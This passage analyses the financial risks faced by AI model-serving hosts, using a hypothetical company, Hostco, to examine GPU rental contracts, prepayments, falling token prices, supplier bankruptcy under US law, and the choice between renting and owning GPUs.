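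A host is better protected if its customers make commitments similar to its own. If half of Hostco's revenue came from customers with fixed prices, its revenue would fall only to $800 million, and it would make a profit of $22 million. This works only if those customers can pay and don't demand a new price.

Real hosts may have shorter commitments than Hostco. Nishball and colleagues found that serving companies refuse to sign for more than a year and would rather go without GPUs. The three- to five-year terms that Srivastava described are what suppliers were asking for, and Baseten may not have agreed to them. If Hostco's fixed contracts all expired evenly over the next year, it would lose $94 million in the first year of lower prices instead of $178 million. But if rents doubled, it would lose $240 million in the first year instead of $30 million.

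Hostco could also try to renegotiate its GPU contracts. US bankruptcy law would let it drop those that had become too expensive, so a supplier might accept a lower rent to keep Hostco out of bankruptcy. If every supplier cut its rent to the market price, Hostco's loss would shrink from $178 million to $10 million. The suppliers' lenders might object, since they lent against the original rent. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists take-or-pay contract disputes among the likely sources of AI data center litigation.

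### How long the cash lasts

Suppose Hostco has $300 million in the bank. It signed its fixed four-year contracts a year ago and paid 25% in advance, or $420 million. If its suppliers apply the prepayment evenly over the four years, $315 million is still unused, so Hostco has more money tied up with its suppliers than in the bank.

This prepayment helps Hostco when token prices fall. Hostco loses $178 million a year, but $105 million of that is rent it has already paid, so its cash falls by only $73 million a year. Hostco can keep operating until the contracts end.

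If the suppliers instead apply the prepayment to rent for the final year, Hostco's cash falls by the full $178 million a year and runs out after 20 months, four months before the prepaid year begins. If customers also take a month longer to pay, Hostco has $50 million less cash. A host's survival can therefore depend on the contract clause that sets when the supplier credits a prepayment.

Some suppliers offer one-year contracts but want up to 100% of the money in advance, according to Nishball and colleagues. At the one-year price of $6.75 an hour, full prepayment is about $59,000 per GPU. A four-year contract at $4 an hour with 25% in advance costs $35,000 up front, but the host then owes another $105,000. The one-year contract uses more cash now but is much safer if prices fall.

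### Investors stop buying shares

Venture investors were still paying for growth this autumn while high-yield lending slowed. Modal raised $750 million in October (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*), and Fal, which serves image, video and audio models, announced $1.3 billion in November (Rojas, 2026, *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B*). With Baseten's $3 billion in December, the three raised just over $5 billion in less than two months. Nexithon Technologies reports that Fireworks was also seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

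If that money stopped, Hostco would still be profitable, but its growth would slow sharply. If its startup customers cut their spending and its revenue fell 15%, its $90 million profit could fund the prepayment on enough four-year contracts to increase its GPU capacity by about 18% a year, far slower than the growth Baseten's investors were paying for.

A host that was already losing money would be in serious trouble. If Hostco spent an extra $300 million a year on staff, sales and free usage, it would lose $210 million a year after the fall in revenue, and its cash would last 17 months. It could survive by cutting that spending. The danger is greatest when funding stops and token prices fall at the same time, because the host then needs to raise money to pay for GPU contracts it has already signed.

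### A supplier fails

In the table's example, one supplier provides 30% of Hostco's fixed GPU contracts, worth $126 million a year. Hostco loses $14 million of gross profit from two months without those GPUs, plus $95 million of unused prepayment. If rents had also doubled, it would lose $244 million for the year and have to pay another $252 million upfront for four-year replacement contracts. That would use up most of its cash.

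Some suppliers already have weak finances. Second Order by TKN reports that ChronoScale, a small neocloud, billed $41.5 million in the quarter to August but spent $45.6 million providing the service. A supplier's landlord can also run into trouble. Core Scientific, CoreWeave's landlord, has drawn $925 million of a 364-day loan. It can draw the remaining $200 million only while its market value is at least $3 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, 2026).

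A default doesn't always lead to a bankruptcy case. GPU lenders can often take over the separate company that holds the equipment and customer contracts, and Hostco would then keep renting from that company under its new owner. The lenders might also tell Hostco to pay them directly. Property loans often allow this. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) explains that a landlord may collect rent until it defaults on the loan, after which the lender can claim the rent.

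If the supplier files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes, lenders generally can't seize its GPUs without the court's permission. Hostco can't end its contract just because of the filing either, because, as CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* explains, US law invalidates clauses that end a contract on bankruptcy.

If the court approves, the supplier can then assume or reject each customer contract under section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (*Executory contracts and unexpired leases*), which covers most contracts that both sides still have to perform.

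Assuming a contract means keeping it, and the supplier must first fix most past defaults or show that it soon will. The supplier must also accept the contract's burdens along with its benefits, according to the law firm Williams Mullen, so it couldn't keep Hostco's monthly payments and cancel Hostco's prepaid credit. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), says the supplier can usually transfer the contract to a buyer, even if the contract forbids transfers.

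Rejecting a contract means breaking it, so Hostco would lose the service and have a claim for damages. The supplier may take months to decide whether to reject, but a customer can ask the court for an earlier decision, according to the guide *Executory Contracts and Unexpired Leases*.

The supplier's decision will probably depend on the market rent. Suppose Hostco's contract price is $4 per GPU-hour and the prepayment covers $1 of that, so the supplier receives $3 in new cash. If other customers would pay $6, the supplier has good reason to reject the contract or demand more money. If they would pay only $2, it will want to keep Hostco. Hostco is therefore likely to lose its cheap contracts and remain bound by its expensive ones.

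Prepaying also makes rejection more likely, because it reduces the rent Hostco still has to pay. At a market rent of $3.50, the supplier would earn more by replacing Hostco. Without the prepayment, Hostco would be paying the full $4, and the supplier would want to keep Hostco as a customer.

Neoclouds are most likely to fail when rents are low, and their customers will then probably keep their service. But a neocloud may also fail while rents are high, because its power arrives late or it can't refinance a loan. One expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) predicts a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers, because the chips and data centers still have value. Greg Clark of the IT company GDT is less confident and warns that customers can't assume they will find replacement capacity.

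### What happens to a prepayment

Hostco's unused prepayment would probably be only an unsecured claim. The US law that gives priority to some customer deposits covers only individuals buying for personal use. If unsecured creditors recovered 3 cents on the dollar, about what Global Crossing's creditors received in shares and debt, Hostco would get back less than $3 million of its $95 million.

Money that Hostco pays after the supplier files for bankruptcy is safer than money it paid before. If Hostco keeps performing a contract that the supplier later rejects, its resulting losses can count as an administrative expense, which ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured claims.

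Hostco could ask the supplier to hold its prepayment in a separate account. Disputes over customer money at bankrupt crypto companies suggest how a court might treat that money. According to ABI's summary of those cases, the factors include who owned the money under the contract and whether anyone can trace it after the company mixed it with other funds. But a neocloud usually wants a prepayment to spend on GPUs. A bank's promise to refund the money would protect Hostco better, though the supplier would have to pay the bank for it.

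### What a non-disturbance agreement protects

A non-disturbance agreement is a lender's promise not to evict a paying tenant if the lender takes over the property. In return, the tenant accepts that the lender's claim ranks ahead of the lease and agrees to treat the new owner as its landlord. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Le Tote Inc* (2020) describes such an exchange, in which a retail tenant subordinated its master lease to a loan on 24 properties.

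Data center tenants usually want more than this, as Torys' *SNDA agreements in data centre finance* (2025) explains. They often insist that an experienced operator own or run the site after a takeover. The lender wants time to fix the landlord's failures, and to foreclose if necessary, before the tenant can leave. A common compromise requires a minimum level of service during that time.

These agreements normally protect the neocloud that leases the building. Hostco is only the neocloud's customer, so it would need its own promise from the neocloud's GPU lenders. A bankrupt neocloud could still reject Hostco's contract, because that promise would bind only the lenders.

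US law gives some other customers more protection. A tenant can usually stay in a building after a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a licensee of patents or software can also keep its rights. The firm adds that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that rejection breaks a contract but doesn't undo it, so a licensee generally keeps the rights it already had. These protections are unlikely to help Hostco much, because it needs the supplier to provide power, network connections and repairs every day.

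No large neocloud appears to have gone through a US bankruptcy, so it is unclear how a court would treat GPU contracts. It might treat a contract for particular machines as an equipment lease, and a contract for a quantity of computing as a service agreement. A contract that also includes the supplier's software might get some of the protection that licences have. Suppliers based abroad, such as Nscale in London, may fall under different laws.

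### Renters, part-owners and borrowers

A host that owns GPUs has less to lose from a supplier's failure, though it still needs someone to provide a building and power. The next table compares three ways for Hostco to obtain the roughly 12,000 GPUs that its fixed contracts cover. The figures are yearly cash before tax and exclude prepayments. They are based on a rent of $4 an hour, a purchase price of $69,000 per GPU, running costs of 67 cents an hour and a loan at 12% interest for 80% of the price.

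| How Hostco obtains the GPUs | Usual year | Market rents double | Token prices and rents fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents them all | $150 million | −$30 million | −$178 million |
| Rents half and buys half with cash | $325 million | $145 million | −$3 million |
| Buys them all with a five-year loan | $316 million | $136 million | −$12 million |

Owning looks better in every column of the table, partly because the $4 rent includes the supplier's profit. But the table leaves out the money Hostco needs at the start. The part-owner needs about $414 million for its GPUs, more than Hostco has in the bank. The borrower needs a $165 million down payment and a lender willing to back a startup.

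Besides being $12 million short, the borrower could lose 70% of its GPUs. After the fall in token prices, its debt service coverage is only 0.94, well below the minimum of 1.15 to 1.35 on CoreWeave's loans, so its lenders could declare a default and take the GPUs. The part-owner has lost nearly as much cash but has no lender that can do this. If the loan lasted three years instead of five, the borrower would be $104 million short.

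Baseten, Fireworks and Modal were renting their computing hardware in May, Together AI partly owns its hardware, and General Compute has arranged to borrow. According to Second Order by TKN, Lightning AI, which sells GPU hours and software, bought its GPUs outright.

### When failed suppliers' GPUs become cheap

A wave of neocloud failures could help hosts that have cash and few commitments. If forced sales pushed GPU rents down by 60% while token prices fell by 40%, Hostco would make $110 million with no fixed contracts but lose $142 million with its present ones. A new company could do even better by signing long contracts at the low rents.

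Hostco could also buy GPUs. If they sold for a third of their original price, $300 million would buy about 13,000, or three quarters of the number it rents in total. Hostco would still need powered space for them, which the seller's landlord might provide. But a host that has paid above-market rent for months probably won't have $300 million left.

Feeley expects the buyers to be investment-grade companies that own power. He quotes Musk predicting "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk's SpaceX could be one of the buyers, and if such companies bought the GPUs for their own models, less of the cheap capacity would reach serving companies.

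GPUs could also become cheap without any bankruptcies. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data center lawyer at Haynes Boone, told Bisnow that many of the largest neocloud customers are big technology companies that need GPUs only until their own data centers open. When those customers leave, neoclouds may have to rent their GPUs to smaller customers for less.

### What users lose when a host fails

If a host fails, its customers can usually run the same open model elsewhere. Switching takes very little work for customers who buy a standard model through a router. The replacement may be slower or may have compressed the weights differently, so customers should test its answers before relying on them.

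Customers with custom models have more to lose. They need a copy of their trained weights, and probably their training data and tests as well. If those files exist only on the host's servers, a customer may have trouble retrieving them after the staff have left, even if it legally owns them. Any prepaid credit with the host will probably be an unsecured claim, like Hostco's prepayment to its supplier.

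If a large host fails, its rivals may not have room for all of its customers at once, because new GPUs can take more than a year to arrive. But the host's suppliers will want to lease its GPUs to someone else, and rivals that take over those leases can serve its customers on the same machines. Users could face days or weeks of poor service during the switch.

A failing host may also find a buyer before it has to shut down. faizank lists nine companies that served models or provided related tools and didn't remain independent. Buyers acquired seven, including Replicate and OctoAI, and the other two closed. A new owner can still end the service or move it to its own cloud.

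Clark suggests running the most important work with two suppliers at once, but admits that this is expensive. Open weights can make it cheaper, because a customer that uses a standard model can open an account with a second supplier and pay by the token only when it needs that supplier. A customer with a large custom model may have to reserve GPUs that usually sit idle. Storing a spare copy of the weights costs very little, but keeping an eight-GPU server on standby costs about $280,000 a year at $4 per GPU-hour.
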